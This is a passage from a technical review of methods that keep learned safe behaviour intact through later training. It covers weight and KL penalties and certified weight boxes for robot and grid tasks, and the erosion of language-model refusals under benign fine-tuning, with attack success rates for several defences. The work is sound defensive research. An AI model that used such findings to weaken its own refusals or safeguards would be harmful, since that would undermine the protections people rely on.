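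EWC avoided most of that loss of transfer. It forgot slightly less than L2, and its transfer was −0.127. Despite its faults, the diagonal Fisher estimate is evidently far better than treating every weight alike. But EWC still lost all the benefit that the unpenalised network got from earlier tasks.

The low forgetting and small drop in transfer under PPO are weaker evidence for weight penalties than they seem, because the arm had not learned much in the first place. Without a penalty, its success rate just after training on each task (final success plus forgetting) averaged only 44% under PPO, compared with 98% under SAC. With EWC, the PPO average was 39%.

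Even so, EWC reduced forgetting under PPO from 0.271 to 0.015 in the experiments by Dziarmaga and colleagues. It made little difference with the same algorithm in the experiments by Coursey and colleagues and by Nolle and colleagues. Separate output heads could explain the contrast, because Dziarmaga and colleagues followed the Continual World set-up, in which each task has its own head and training on one task doesn't change the others.

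Transfer figures from different set-ups are only loosely comparable. For example, PackNet with SAC had a transfer of −0.735 here but 0.19 in *Continual World*.

### Longer memories and mixed methods

Unlike cloning, Kaplanis and colleagues' policy consolidation needs no store of old states and no signal that the task has changed. It ties the current policy to a hidden copy that changes more slowly, ties that copy to a slower one, and so on through seven hidden networks. Each network resists changes to its behaviour four times as strongly as the one before.

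The method grew out of an earlier one that linked individual weights in the same kind of chain. Kaplanis and colleagues replaced the distances between weights with KL divergences because similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. They didn't compare the two chains, which would have been a nearly ideal test of the question here. Their baselines were versions of PPO, which limit how far a policy moves from its most recent version, so the experiments mainly show the effect of a longer memory of past policies.

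Agents with policy consolidation did better than PPO agents. The agents switched between two similar tasks every million steps, for 20 million steps in total. On the two simulated humanoid tasks, none of the PPO agents learned both, while the agent with policy consolidation kept improving on each. In a wrestling game between two simulated robots, the final agents with policy consolidation beat almost all of their own earlier versions, while several of the PPO agents lost to many of theirs.

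Policy consolidation, like kickstarting, computes its penalty on current states. It may have avoided kickstarting's problem because the tasks in each pair were similar, so practice on one kept the agent in situations relevant to the other. It could well do worse with a hazard that occurs in only one task of a pair.

More recent work mixes the two approaches. The method in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* combines distillation from separate teachers with freezing some of the shared model's weights. When it adds modules for new tasks, it first trains only these modules and the part that chooses between modules. It then trains all the modules, old and new, while the shared layers stay frozen.

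The method keeps less than 10% of the teachers' demonstrations, and how it selects them matters for safety. It cuts each demonstration into slices of time, averages the robot's observations within each slice, and picks demonstrations that differ as much as possible from one another, to avoid storing the same dominant solution many times. But averaging can hide a short event. If a slice lasts 50 steps and the gripper comes dangerously close to the mug for five of them, the near miss contributes only a tenth of the average. The demonstration may then look almost the same as one with no near miss, so that the method is unlikely to keep it.

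*CRoSS* (Denker, 2026), a newer benchmark, could make a comparison under cost limits easier to run. It provides long sequences of tasks for a simulated arm with seven joints and for a wheeled robot with a bumper sensor. For tasks in which the robot shouldn't touch anything, the cost could simply be the number of bumper contacts.

### From average success to a cost limit

An agent earns most of its reward in common situations, so an agent trained with a penalty that preserves its behaviour there will score well. It can still break a constraint in situations too rare to affect its score.

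Suppose the arm has a cost limit of 900 per episode at the faucet. After button training, it still closes the faucet but knocks over the mug in 3% of episodes, at a cost of 36,000 each time. The average cost is then 1,080 per episode, which is over the limit. The success rate falls by at most three points, and may not fall at all if the arm still closes the faucet in those episodes. The confidence interval for cloning's success rate over twenty tasks runs from 0.81 to 0.85, so a drop this small could easily go unnoticed. *Continual World* tests each task on ten episodes at a time, and there is a 74% chance that none of the ten would include an accident.

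Averages over tasks can hide much larger losses on individual tasks. EWC's average forgetting in *Continual World* was only 0.02, but almost all of it came from the first task, hammering, where the success rate fell by 38 points by the end of the sequence. No other task lost more than nine points. This may be because the benchmark's running penalty is weakest during the second task, when it includes the importances of only one earlier task. Later penalties then hold the network near weights that have already lost some of the skill.

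The best method on average can be the worst at protecting a particular task, so an operator with a limit on every task might rank the methods differently. L2 had a much lower average success rate than EWC but lost no more than nine points on any task. It did this by learning the new tasks badly.

The researchers also chose each penalty's strength to maximise average success at the end. Under a cost limit, one would instead choose the strength that gives the best new-task learning while keeping every old task's cost within its limit. This would probably favour stronger penalties, which could reduce new learning more than in these experiments, especially for EWC.

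Forgetting a constraint is also harder to correct than forgetting how to earn reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent without a penalty regained part of its lost skill once it returned to Room 7, and its failures there wasted only training time. An arm that has forgotten to avoid the mug could also relearn this from its cost signal, but only by knocking the mug over again.

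## Proofs with small experiments: weight regions certified to keep safe behaviour

Neither kind of penalty guarantees that an arm will still avoid the mug after its next task, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty of finite strength. *SafeAdapt* replaces the penalty with hard limits on the weights. Like EWC, it restricts how far each weight can move, but it sets the limits by checking what the policy does. Before training on the new task, a program finds a range for each weight such that every policy within those ranges provably acts safely in the old task's dangerous states. The proof is sound, but the experiments compare the method with only one penalty, EWC at a single strength.

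### From a list of states to a box of weights

The first phase builds a dataset from a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, which is a grid of ice with holes, the rule forbids stepping into a hole from the square next to it. A program goes through every state of the old task, keeps those with at least one unsafe action, and lists the safe actions for each. The paper calls these entries safe demonstrations, although they are not recorded from anyone's behaviour and can include states that the old policy never visits.

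The old policy must act safely in every listed state. Training on reward doesn't ensure this, so the researchers trained the policy further on the listed safe actions until it met the requirement. These experiments therefore test EWC better than those of Coursey and colleagues, where plain EWC had no safe policy to preserve.

In the second phase, the program centres a box on the old weights, so that weight i can move by up to r_i in either direction. It looks for the largest box in which every policy is safe on the list by maximising the sum of log r_i. In the third phase, any gradient-based algorithm can train the policy on the new task. After each update, the program clips any weight outside the box to the nearest edge. If a weight's limits are 0 and 4 and an update takes it to 4.3, clipping returns it to 4. The method doesn't penalise movement inside the box, whereas EWC penalises any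 movement away from the old weights.

### Certifying every policy in the box

A box contains infinitely many policies, so no one can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead computes a range for each of the network's outputs that holds for all weights in the box. If a weight lies between 1 and 3 and its input between 2 and 4, their product lies between 2 and 12. For each unit, the method adds up these ranges and applies the activation function to both ends of the total, then passes the new range to the next layer. This works for most activation functions because they never decrease.

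At the end, every action has a lowest and highest possible score in each listed state. If some safe action's lowest score is above every unsafe action's highest score, no policy in the box gives an unsafe action the highest score there. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the general method that SafeAdapt applies to reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Provably Safe Model Updates*, reports that the calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network normally.

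The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose the score for braking is 3h and the score for swinging is 2h, where h is the output of a hidden unit. Braking scores higher whenever h is positive. If the box lets h vary from 1 to 3, the score for braking ranges from 3 to 9 and the score for swinging from 2 to 6. The lowest score for braking is below the highest for swinging, so the test fails, although no policy in the box would swing. *SafeAdapt* notes that tighter methods could replace this one but would need more computation.

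Enlarging the box by gradient steps requires a measure of safety that changes smoothly, but "the top action is safe" is either true or false. The paper instead uses a surrogate, the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions, calculated from the worst-case scores in the listed state where that total is lowest. If a state has m safe actions, a total above m/(1 + m) proves that the top action is safe, because at least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/(1 + m), while the unsafe actions together have less than that. The program applies the threshold for the largest m to every state, so with three safe actions out of four, the total must exceed 0.75.

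Below the threshold, a policy can become unsafe even as the total probability of its safe actions rises. In an example from the paper, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one has 0.40. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61, but makes the unsafe action the most likely. The test can also reject a safe policy. If one safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the policy picks the safe action, but its safe total of 0.25 is below the required 0.5. Dividing the scores by a small temperature reduces the problem of rejecting safe policies, because it pushes the leading action's probability towards 1 without changing which action leads.

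The program widens the box step by step and uses a Lagrange multiplier to counter the widening when the surrogate falls below the threshold. Since this search can overshoot, a separate check certifies the final box.

### A box for the two-weight policy

The two-weight policy from the earlier calculation shows how much freedom such a box gives. The arm brakes with probability σ(w·φ), so braking is its most likely action whenever w·φ is positive. The old weights are (2, 2). Beside the mug, φ is (1, 1), and if the weights can move by r_1 and r_2, the lowest possible logit is

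(2 − r_1) + (2 − r_2) = 4 − r_1 − r_2

Braking therefore remains the more likely action as long as r_1 + r_2 is less than 4. The largest box has r_1 and r_2 both just under 2, so each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 4. On the fast approach to the mug, φ is (0, 1) and the lowest logit is 2 − r_2, which is also positive, so the same box covers both hazards.

At the button, φ is (1, −1), and the new task rewards braking. Training can take the weights almost to the corner (4, 0), where the arm brakes at the button with a probability of 0.98. But on the fast approach it now brakes with a probability just above 0.5. The certificate still holds because it applies to an arm that always takes its most likely action. If the arm instead draws its actions at random from the policy, it swings on nearly half of its fast approaches.

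A stricter certificate could require the arm to brake beside the mug with a probability of at least 0.95. The logit there would have to stay above 2.94, so r_1 + r_2 could be at most 1.06, and the arm could raise its braking probability at the button to at most 0.74. No box could guarantee 0.95 for the fast approach, because the old policy brakes there with a probability of 0.88.

The original box also leaves out (6, 2), the safe solution to the button task from the earlier calculation. SafeAdapt's limits extend equally far in both directions, so a box that let the first weight rise by 4 would also let it fall by 4, which isn't safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow separate upper and lower limits. In this example, the first weight could then rise without limit, since raising it never makes the arm less careful near the mug.

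Another solution is to compute a new box partway through training. Around (4, 2), the largest box runs from 0 to 8 for the first weight and from 0 to 4 for the second, so it includes (6, 2). Every policy during training remains certified. Computing the new box requires the old task's states, which the program can generate again from the rule. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recompute boxes from stored examples, whereas the SafeAdapt experiments use one fixed box.

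A region based on Fisher information would be easier to compute, but it wouldn't prove that behaviour stays safe. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues describe safe updates to language models as an ellipsoid in which ½ΔᵀFΔ stays below a limit, which relies on the quadratic approximation to the loss of safe behaviour. In the two-weight example, an ellipsoid for the state beside the mug with a limit of 0.15 nats would include (0, 0), where the actual KL divergence is 0.60 nats and the arm brakes only half the time.

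### The guarantee and its assumptions

*SafeAdapt* proves that for all weights in the box, the most likely action is safe in every state of the old task that has an unsafe action. As long as its weights stay in the box, an agent that takes its most likely action therefore never makes an unsafe move on the old task, wherever it starts and however many updates it has had.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

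- The task has a finite number of states and actions.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The old policy passes the surrogate test.
- The agent always takes its most likely action.

The designer must know which actions are unsafe, but not the probabilities with which the environment responds to them.

Within these limits, the guarantee is much stronger than the bounds based on KL divergence, which weaken as episodes get longer. It also holds for an arm that learns a shorter path and passes the mug ten times instead of once, because the chance of an unsafe move is zero on every pass.

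However, the rule covers only the next step, and a fast-moving arm may need ten steps to stop. On the last step before a collision, every action may knock the mug over, which breaks the second assumption. Ten steps earlier, no action is immediately dangerous, so that state isn't on the list. The paper suggests deriving the rule from a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions as the agent runs and could take later steps into account. But building a shield typically requires a model of the environment, which the method doesn't otherwise need.

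Like the KL bounds, the guarantee covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, the box doesn't stop the agent from falling into the new task's holes while it learns.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The experiments use Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, a grid in which the agent gains 1 for each safe apple it collects and loses 1 for each poisoned one. Between tasks, the holes or apples move. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with further PPO training without a penalty. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent was still safe on the old task, followed by its reward on the new one.

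| Environment | PPO | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | 10%, 1.00 | 60%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | 0%, 1.00 | 30%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | 0%, 1.00 | 10%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | 0%, 1.00 | 12%, 1.00 | 100%, 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | 100%, 0.96 | 100%, 0.86 | 100%, 0.96 |

The paper reports ten runs per environment, but the figures for the 8×8 map match seven or one out of eight runs. On that map, one run with SafeAdapt apparently failed to learn the new task. The researchers suggest that a larger network or better-tuned settings might help, since they used the same network and settings for every map size.

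EWC lost safety in Frozen Lake, where unsafe actions in a few states were enough to cause accidents. On the standard map, PPO without a penalty chose a safe action in 88% of the listed states, but nine of its ten runs were unsafe. On the diagonal maps, EWC's share of safe choices rose from 67% to 79% as the map grew, while its share of safe runs fell from 30% to 12%. A longer route probably takes the agent past more holes, and one wrong step can end the episode.

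In Poisoned Apple, PPO and EWC each chose a safe action in 93% of the listed states, but none of their runs on the old task was unsafe, so by that measure neither had forgotten the constraint. Their actions had become unsafe only in states that the agent didn't reach. The certificate would have made a difference only if something had put the agent in one of those states.

SafeAdapt keeps the agent safe on the old task but doesn't guarantee that it can still do that task. Its average reward there was between 0.80 and 1.00 on the Frozen Lake maps, so some runs avoided the holes without reaching the goal. According to the paper, the box may not contain a good policy for either task.

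Frozen Lake may be an easy case for finding a good policy inside the box, because the network receives the task's identity as an input. If that input is 0 during the old task, the weights attached to it have no effect on old behaviour, so the certificate does not limit them. Poisoned Apple has no such input, but SafeAdapt still matched the best new-task reward there.

### One penalty at one strength

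*SafeAdapt* reports in its abstract that "regularisation-based baselines" forgot the safety constraints, but EWC was the only such baseline it tested. It applied EWC only to the actor, with λ = 5,000 in both environments. The paper discusses distillation methods as related work but didn't test any penalty on behaviour.

A stronger EWC penalty might have done better. Every EWC run in Frozen Lake earned the full reward on the new task, so a somewhat higher λ may not have hurt learning there. Raising λ was more likely to hurt learning in Poisoned Apple, where one run already seems not to have learned the new task at all. EWC's average of 0.86 fits nine runs that scored 0.96 and one that scored −0.04, the same as the old policy.

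The methods also used different information. SafeAdapt had a complete list of dangerous states with the safe actions for each, while EWC estimated its importances from at most 1,000 states from the old task's training, without safety labels. Some of SafeAdapt's advantage could come from the list rather than the box. A KL penalty computed on the same listed states would help separate the two effects, and it is the most obvious experiment missing from the paper.

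In a small grid, someone could also train with such a penalty, test the finished policy in every listed state, and raise β if it fails. According to the paper, checking a policy after an update requires resource-intensive evaluations. That is a reasonable objection for a physical robot, but a 4×4 grid has only 16 squares, and testing each one takes one pass through the network.

Certifying in advance makes more sense when no one can repeat the old tests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention developers who no longer have the old data, and outside users who want to adapt a published model. A publisher could release the limits along with the model, and anyone could then train within them without seeing the original test data.

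### Room to learn inside the box

The interval ranges tend to get looser as networks get deeper. Uncertainty in the early layers contributes most to the final ranges, so the largest certified box may leave those layers almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiments on CIFAR-10 images they kept most of a pretrained network fixed after the first task and updated only the final classifier.

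Restricting training to the last linear layer makes the certificate exact for each listed state. The inputs to that layer are then fixed and each action has its own weights, so the lowest safe score and the highest unsafe score can occur at the same weights. But the policy can then use only the features the earlier layers already provide.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their boxes kept growing during the search, but that boxes from early in the search allowed the best learning on the next task. The search tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the weights that affected it most almost no room to change. They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them during training.

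In one experiment on images of digits, a network trained inside an ordinary box reached only 0.20 accuracy on the second task. The researchers then used a little data from that task to estimate which weights it would need. They froze the least important 82.5% and enlarged the box along the rest, which raised accuracy to 0.73. Without data from the next task, the best average was 0.39. Results varied a lot between runs, but the gain is large enough to suggest that a designer should know something about the next task before setting the box.

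Each new task can shrink the available space, because the weights have to stay inside every earlier box. Suppose the two-weight policy finishes button training at (3.5, 0.5) and must now keep braking at the button as well. The largest box for this behaviour runs from 2 to 5 for the first weight and from −1 to 2 for the second. The two boxes overlap in a square with a quarter of the first box's area. Recomputing a joint box from stored states avoids some of this loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that it greatly improved accuracy in their hardest setting with digit images.

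The image experiments compare certified boxes with EWC and learning without forgetting, the behaviour penalty that uses the new task's inputs. With digit images, every method kept its earlier skills when the network was told which task it was doing. When it wasn't told, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, and the certified boxes were competitive with both penalties. Neither penalty guarantees a minimum accuracy, so getting a certificate with little or no loss of average accuracy is a good result, though it is weak evidence about rare hazards.

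Training on two digit tasks also took longer with certified boxes, at 43 seconds compared with about 15 seconds for either penalty. Finding the box took 13 of those 43 seconds.

### Tasks with too many states to list

*SafeAdapt* uses small grids because the researchers could list every dangerous state in them and check the certificate from start to finish. A robot arm's positions and speeds vary continuously, so a program can't list all its dangerous states. The paper leaves such continuous tasks to future work.

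The general method can certify an average over sampled states instead. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/p)/(2N)) to the error rate measured on N independent samples, where p is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With p = 0.05, certifying an error rate below 1% takes about 15,000 samples, even if no policy in the box makes an error on any of them. An exact calculation for this zero-error case needs only about 300 samples. The samples must also not be used to choose the box.

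Even a 1% error rate could mean several dangerous actions in an episode of 500 steps. A policy that only has to act safely can also take new routes into states that the old policy never visited, so samples from the old policy don't cover them. Requiring the policy to repeat the old actions keeps it on the old routes but gives it less freedom to learn.

CertAlign, presented at ICML in 2026, certifies that the policy retains its behaviour on the old task. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, tests it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land. Lunar Lander matters because the craft's position and speed are continuous, so a certificate based on a finite set of states proves nothing about the states in between unless the proof also bounds how much the policy can change from one state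 to the next.

Anisimov and colleagues report that CertAlign was the only method to preserve the old behaviour both provably and in tests, and that the agent could still learn something new. Being the only such method means less than it seems to, because ordinary penalties offer no proof and so could not meet the "provably" condition however well they did in the tests.

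## Evidence from language models: keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and other developers often fine-tune those models, training them further on data for a particular job. Fine-tuning can make a model answer requests it used to refuse, even if the new data is harmless. This is the robot arm's problem in another form. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and refusing is the safe behaviour from the first task.

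These experiments also test whether a penalty can preserve safe behaviour without a safety signal in the new training data, which most of the robot studies couldn't test. In those studies, EWC usually had no safe policy to preserve, or worked alongside a cost signal that could explain the results. The language models start out safe, and a fine-tuning set of maths problems contains no signal about safety. If a penalty keeps the refusals intact, it must do so by protecting the old behaviour or by slowing down the new learning.

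The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests whose answers a second model grades as harmful.

### Four ways to protect the same model

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught LLaMA2-7B to be safe with 10,000 examples. Half were refusals of harmful requests, and half were helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems, on judging whether film reviews were positive, or on writing Python code. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several forms of protection, including these four:

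- EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the safety training.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful requests with their refusals and the safe model's raw outputs, and penalises the squared difference between old and new outputs.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's last hidden layer on the new task's inputs, so it uses no safety examples.
- A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each update that would make the model worse on them.

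DER and A-GEM stored 250 safety examples for maths and reviews and 500 for code. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8% | 6.2%, 95.4% | 46.4%, 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8% | 1.6%, 92.2% | 8.7%, 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4% | 2.1%, 94.5% | 4.3%, 18.9% |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0% | 0.7%, 94.4% | 0.5%, 18.9% |
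| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6% | 1.6%, 95.4% | 0.4%, 20.7% |

EWC preserved some refusals on every task, so a weight penalty can protect a safe policy without any cost signal. But the penalty was apparently too weak for maths, where the model gave harmful answers to 45% of the harmful requests, and too strong for code, where the model lost more than half of its score. Alssum and colleagues don't report the penalty strength, λ. If they used one value throughout, the results suggest that the right value depends on the new task, which an operator may not know in advance.

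A better λ might have helped on maths, but probably not on code. A lower value would have restored some coding ability but led to more harmful answers, and a higher one would have done the reverse. DER did better on both measures.

The coding test has 164 problems, so EWC's drop from 34 solved problems to 14 is clear, but DER's drop to 31 could easily be chance. The maths test has 500 problems, which gives each score a standard error of nearly two points, so most of the differences in maths scores are uncertain too.

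DER's squared difference serves a similar purpose to a KL divergence. It has about the same effect as distillation at a very high temperature, so it gives unlikely tokens much more influence than KL(old‖new) does. This may suit refusals, where the danger comes from answers that the safe model almost never gave.

However, the form of the penalty may matter less than whether a method keeps using stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Refresh Learning, another method in the study, trains on stored refusals throughout and adds a step that deliberately forgets some detail. Its attack success rate was at most 0.2%, although its accuracy on reviews fell by eight points. DER and A-GEM also used safety examples throughout fine-tuning, whereas EWC used them only to estimate which weights mattered.

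DER's store contains only harmful requests, so the penalty could make the model refuse harmless ones that sound similar. Attack success rate can't detect this problem, because even a model that refuses everything scores zero. Alssum and colleagues don't report unnecessary refusals for these runs, so whether DER increases them is unknown.

LwF's results are surprising because its penalty never compares the models on a harmful request. Its attack success rates for all three tasks are identical to those in a separate experiment with different training data, so someone may have copied one set of figures into the other table by mistake.

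### A KL penalty without safety prompts

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with a KL penalty in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, and EWC did better. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The KL penalty kept each model close to its original version, but only on the new tasks' data.

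The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the checkpoints after each task, and the average score on maths, medicine and reading. Each figure covers three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7%, 59.1% | 44.2%, 46.5% | 16.6%, 54.2% |
| KL penalty | 33.5%, 61.0% | 43.6%, 46.4% | 17.8%, 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4%, 59.5% | 40.2%, 46.2% | 14.1%, 55.0% |
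| O-LoRA | 16.5%, 55.7% | 23.3%, 47.9% | 6.8%, 58.8% |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1%, 58.9% | 31.9%, 46.8% | 11.8%, 55.0% |
| Selected sample of the data | 10.2%, 60.9% | 18.3%, 46.4% | 6.0%, 58.1% |

EWC had a lower attack success rate than the KL penalty on every model, with similar task scores, but the gap is large only on Qwen2.5. On LLaMA-3.1, the difference is 3.4 points, and the standard deviations are 12 points for EWC and 22 for the KL penalty. Bach and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences between the four stages of training.

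They also don't report the strength of either penalty or how they chose it, although they tried three settings for another baseline, gradient clipping. The KL penalty may have been too weak, but it did have some effect. After the medical training, Qwen2.5 solved 70.8% of the maths problems with the KL penalty and 55.3% without it. The penalty evidently preserved some maths ability for a while but hardly any refusals, as one would expect if the comparison included no harmful requests.

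This fits the game experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, in which a KL penalty on the agent's current states failed to protect skills the agent had stopped using. LwF is the exception, since it also used only new-task inputs. It had the lowest maths score in the first table, so its penalty may have been stronger. Matching the thousands of numbers in a hidden layer is also stricter than matching the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

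EWC lost its lead over the KL penalty in further tests on LLaMA-3.1. With medicine before maths, the attack success rate was 15.5% for EWC and 11.0% for the KL penalty. Changing the order of two tasks therefore made a much larger difference than changing the penalty. On a second set of harmful requests, with the original task order, the rate was 31.0% for EWC, 27.7% for the KL penalty and 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues write that EWC also made LLaMA-3.1 less safe on the first set of requests, but their figures show a slight improvement, from 44.2% to 40.2%.

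In the table, training on a random sample of the data with no penalty preserved more refusals than either penalty on LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen3, without lowering task scores. Some of what a penalty achieves may therefore come from making the model learn less, which a developer can do with less compute by stopping training earlier. The selected sample in the last row, which leaves out examples with unusually large gradients, did even better than the random sample.

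Longer training can also erode protection that looked adequate at first. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on database queries for up to 20 passes through the data. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after 20. They tested four existing defences that train on safety examples alongside the new task. Even with the best of these, the rate rose from 10.8% after five passes to 25.0% after 20. Alssum and colleagues stopped after three passes, and Bach and colleagues after one per task, so their results may be better than they would have been with longer training.

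### Protecting the first few words

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. An answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so the start of an answer to a harmful request is a hazardous state.

A token-weighted constraint takes advantage of this by limiting changes in early tokens much more than in later ones. Fine-tuning normally makes each token of the example answer more likely. Let r be the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, safe one. The constraint multiplies the ordinary gradient for the token at position t by

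w_t = 2 / (1 + r^β_t)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, its weight is 0.02 if β_t is 2, but 0.89 if β_t is 0.1. The tested version uses β_t = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth tokens, and 0.1 for the rest.

This constraint slows further changes in token probabilities, and can nearly stop them for the second to fifth tokens. Unlike the KL penalty in earlier sections, it never pulls a probability back to its old value.

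Llama-2-7B-Chat began with an attack success rate of 1.5%. Each cell in the table below compares ordinary fine-tuning with the constrained version over three runs.

| New task | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4%, then 3.2% with the constraint | 51.7, then 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4%, then 3.2% | 99.1, then 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3%, then 2.0% | 41.7, then 37.4 |

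The constraint prevented most of the damage on the first two tasks with little loss in task score. On maths, there was hardly any damage to prevent, and the score fell by more than four points. Gemma-1.1-7B, the other model, stayed below 3% on all three tasks even with ordinary fine-tuning, so its results provide little evidence about the constraint. The comparison also did not include a weight penalty.

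Like the KL penalty of Bach and colleagues, the constraint uses no harmful requests during fine-tuning. It probably works because a model uses many of the same weights to begin any answer, so limiting changes to how it starts a summary also limits changes to how it responds to a harmful request. The effect depends on the model generalising from one kind of request to another.

An equivalent for the robot arm would concentrate the penalty on the moments that determine whether it swings or brakes. These are harder to find than in a chatbot's answer, where they nearly always come at the start, because the gripper can approach the mug at any point in the episode.

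### Removing conflicting updates

Gradient projection doesn't add a penalty to the loss. It changes the update itself. At each step, A-GEM computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and the gradient s of the loss on stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, learning the new task would make the model worse on the safety examples, and the method replaces g with

g − (g·s / s·s) s

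which has a dot product of zero with s. If there is no conflict, it leaves g alone.

The two-weight policy shows how projection differs from EWC. Suppose the stored example is braking beside the mug. Making that response more likely moves the weights along (1, 1), while learning the button task moves them along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so projection doesn't slow learning on the button task. Learning the opposing task, which rewards swinging beside the mug, moves the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the stored example, so projection removes the whole update. EWC's diagonal penalty couldn't separate the two tasks.

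Projection works well here, but averaging over stored examples can still hide a hazard in one of them. Suppose we also store braking on the fast approach to the mug. At the old weights, projection changes the button task's direction from (1, −1) to about (1.11, −0.15). A small step in this direction makes the arm more likely to brake beside the mug and slightly less likely to brake on the fast approach. The two effects cancel in the average loss, so the method detects no conflict.

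In tests by Alssum and colleagues, A-GEM best combined keeping refusals with learning new tasks. Its attack success rate was at most 1.6%, and it matched ordinary fine-tuning on reviews and code. Projection is guaranteed to keep the loss on the stored examples from rising only for very small steps that follow the projected gradient, so their statement that it ensures this is too strong. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update after projection, which can bring back the conflict with the stored examples.

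O-LoRA uses a related idea, learning each task in weight directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, it kept more refusals on average than either penalty, but its results varied widely. Its task score on Qwen2.5 was also 3.4 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Projection prevents some harm but doesn't repair any, so after removing the part of each update that conflicts with safety, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a multiple of the safety gradient. Each update then also trains the model to be safe. The method therefore partly enforces safety, and its results wouldn't isolate the effect of projection.

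Zhang and colleagues explain why projection might need very little safety data. They found that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main direction. They report that removing conflicts with these directions preserves nearly all of the original safety and keeps performance on the new task. If they are right, refusals are unusually easy to protect. But an arm's hazards may not share one direction, since braking beside a mug and lifting the gripper over it require different movements.

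### Safety as the new task

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection to preserve general skills, such as answering factual questions and following instructions, during safety training. Because safety training is the new task rather than the earlier one, the experiments show how well projection preserves earlier learning, but not whether refusals would survive later fine-tuning.

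OGPSA computes gradients on small sets of general examples and removes the part of the safety update that lies in the space those gradients span. It does this even when the update would have improved general skills, whereas A-GEM changes an update only when there is a conflict.

On Qwen2.5-7B, two stages of safety training raised the score on a test of rejecting harmful requests from 45 to 96 without projection and to 97 with it. The score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection, but only to 64.0 with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, projection raised the final score for following instructions from 43.3 to 57.7 but lowered the final score for rejecting harmful requests from 99.9 to 94.5.

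Sun and colleagues report that projection raised Qwen2.5's average gain over the original model across ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7%. This figure is misleading because it averages percentage changes, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. About 86% of the improvement comes from a test of factual questions on which the model scored 0.53% without projection and 3.03% with it. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests, and the instruction scores are better evidence.

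They also found that reference examples of helpful answers did little for factual accuracy, which was 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when the examples were about truthfulness. As with anchor states, the method protects mainly what its examples cover, which matters for any method that protects old behaviour.

They also found that the protected directions become outdated. When the program computed them only once, factual accuracy was 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without projection. Recomputing them every five steps raised accuracy to 3.35%. EWC also estimates its importances only once per task, so it may have a similar weakness when the weights move far.

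Recomputing lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes without projection to 2 hours 56 minutes with it, although a run with general examples mixed into the training data took over four hours.

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies its projection after the model finishes each task. It splits the total change in weights into a part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks and a part that doesn't, then shrinks the overlapping part. The method handles a sequence of six tasks that teach human preferences, but it also replays old examples, so we can't tell from the results how much the projection contributes.

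### From refusal rates to a cost limit

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives a bad answer when it receives a harmful request. It corresponds to the probability that the arm swings when it is beside the mug. Calculating the expected harm also requires the number of harmful requests and the harm from each bad answer.

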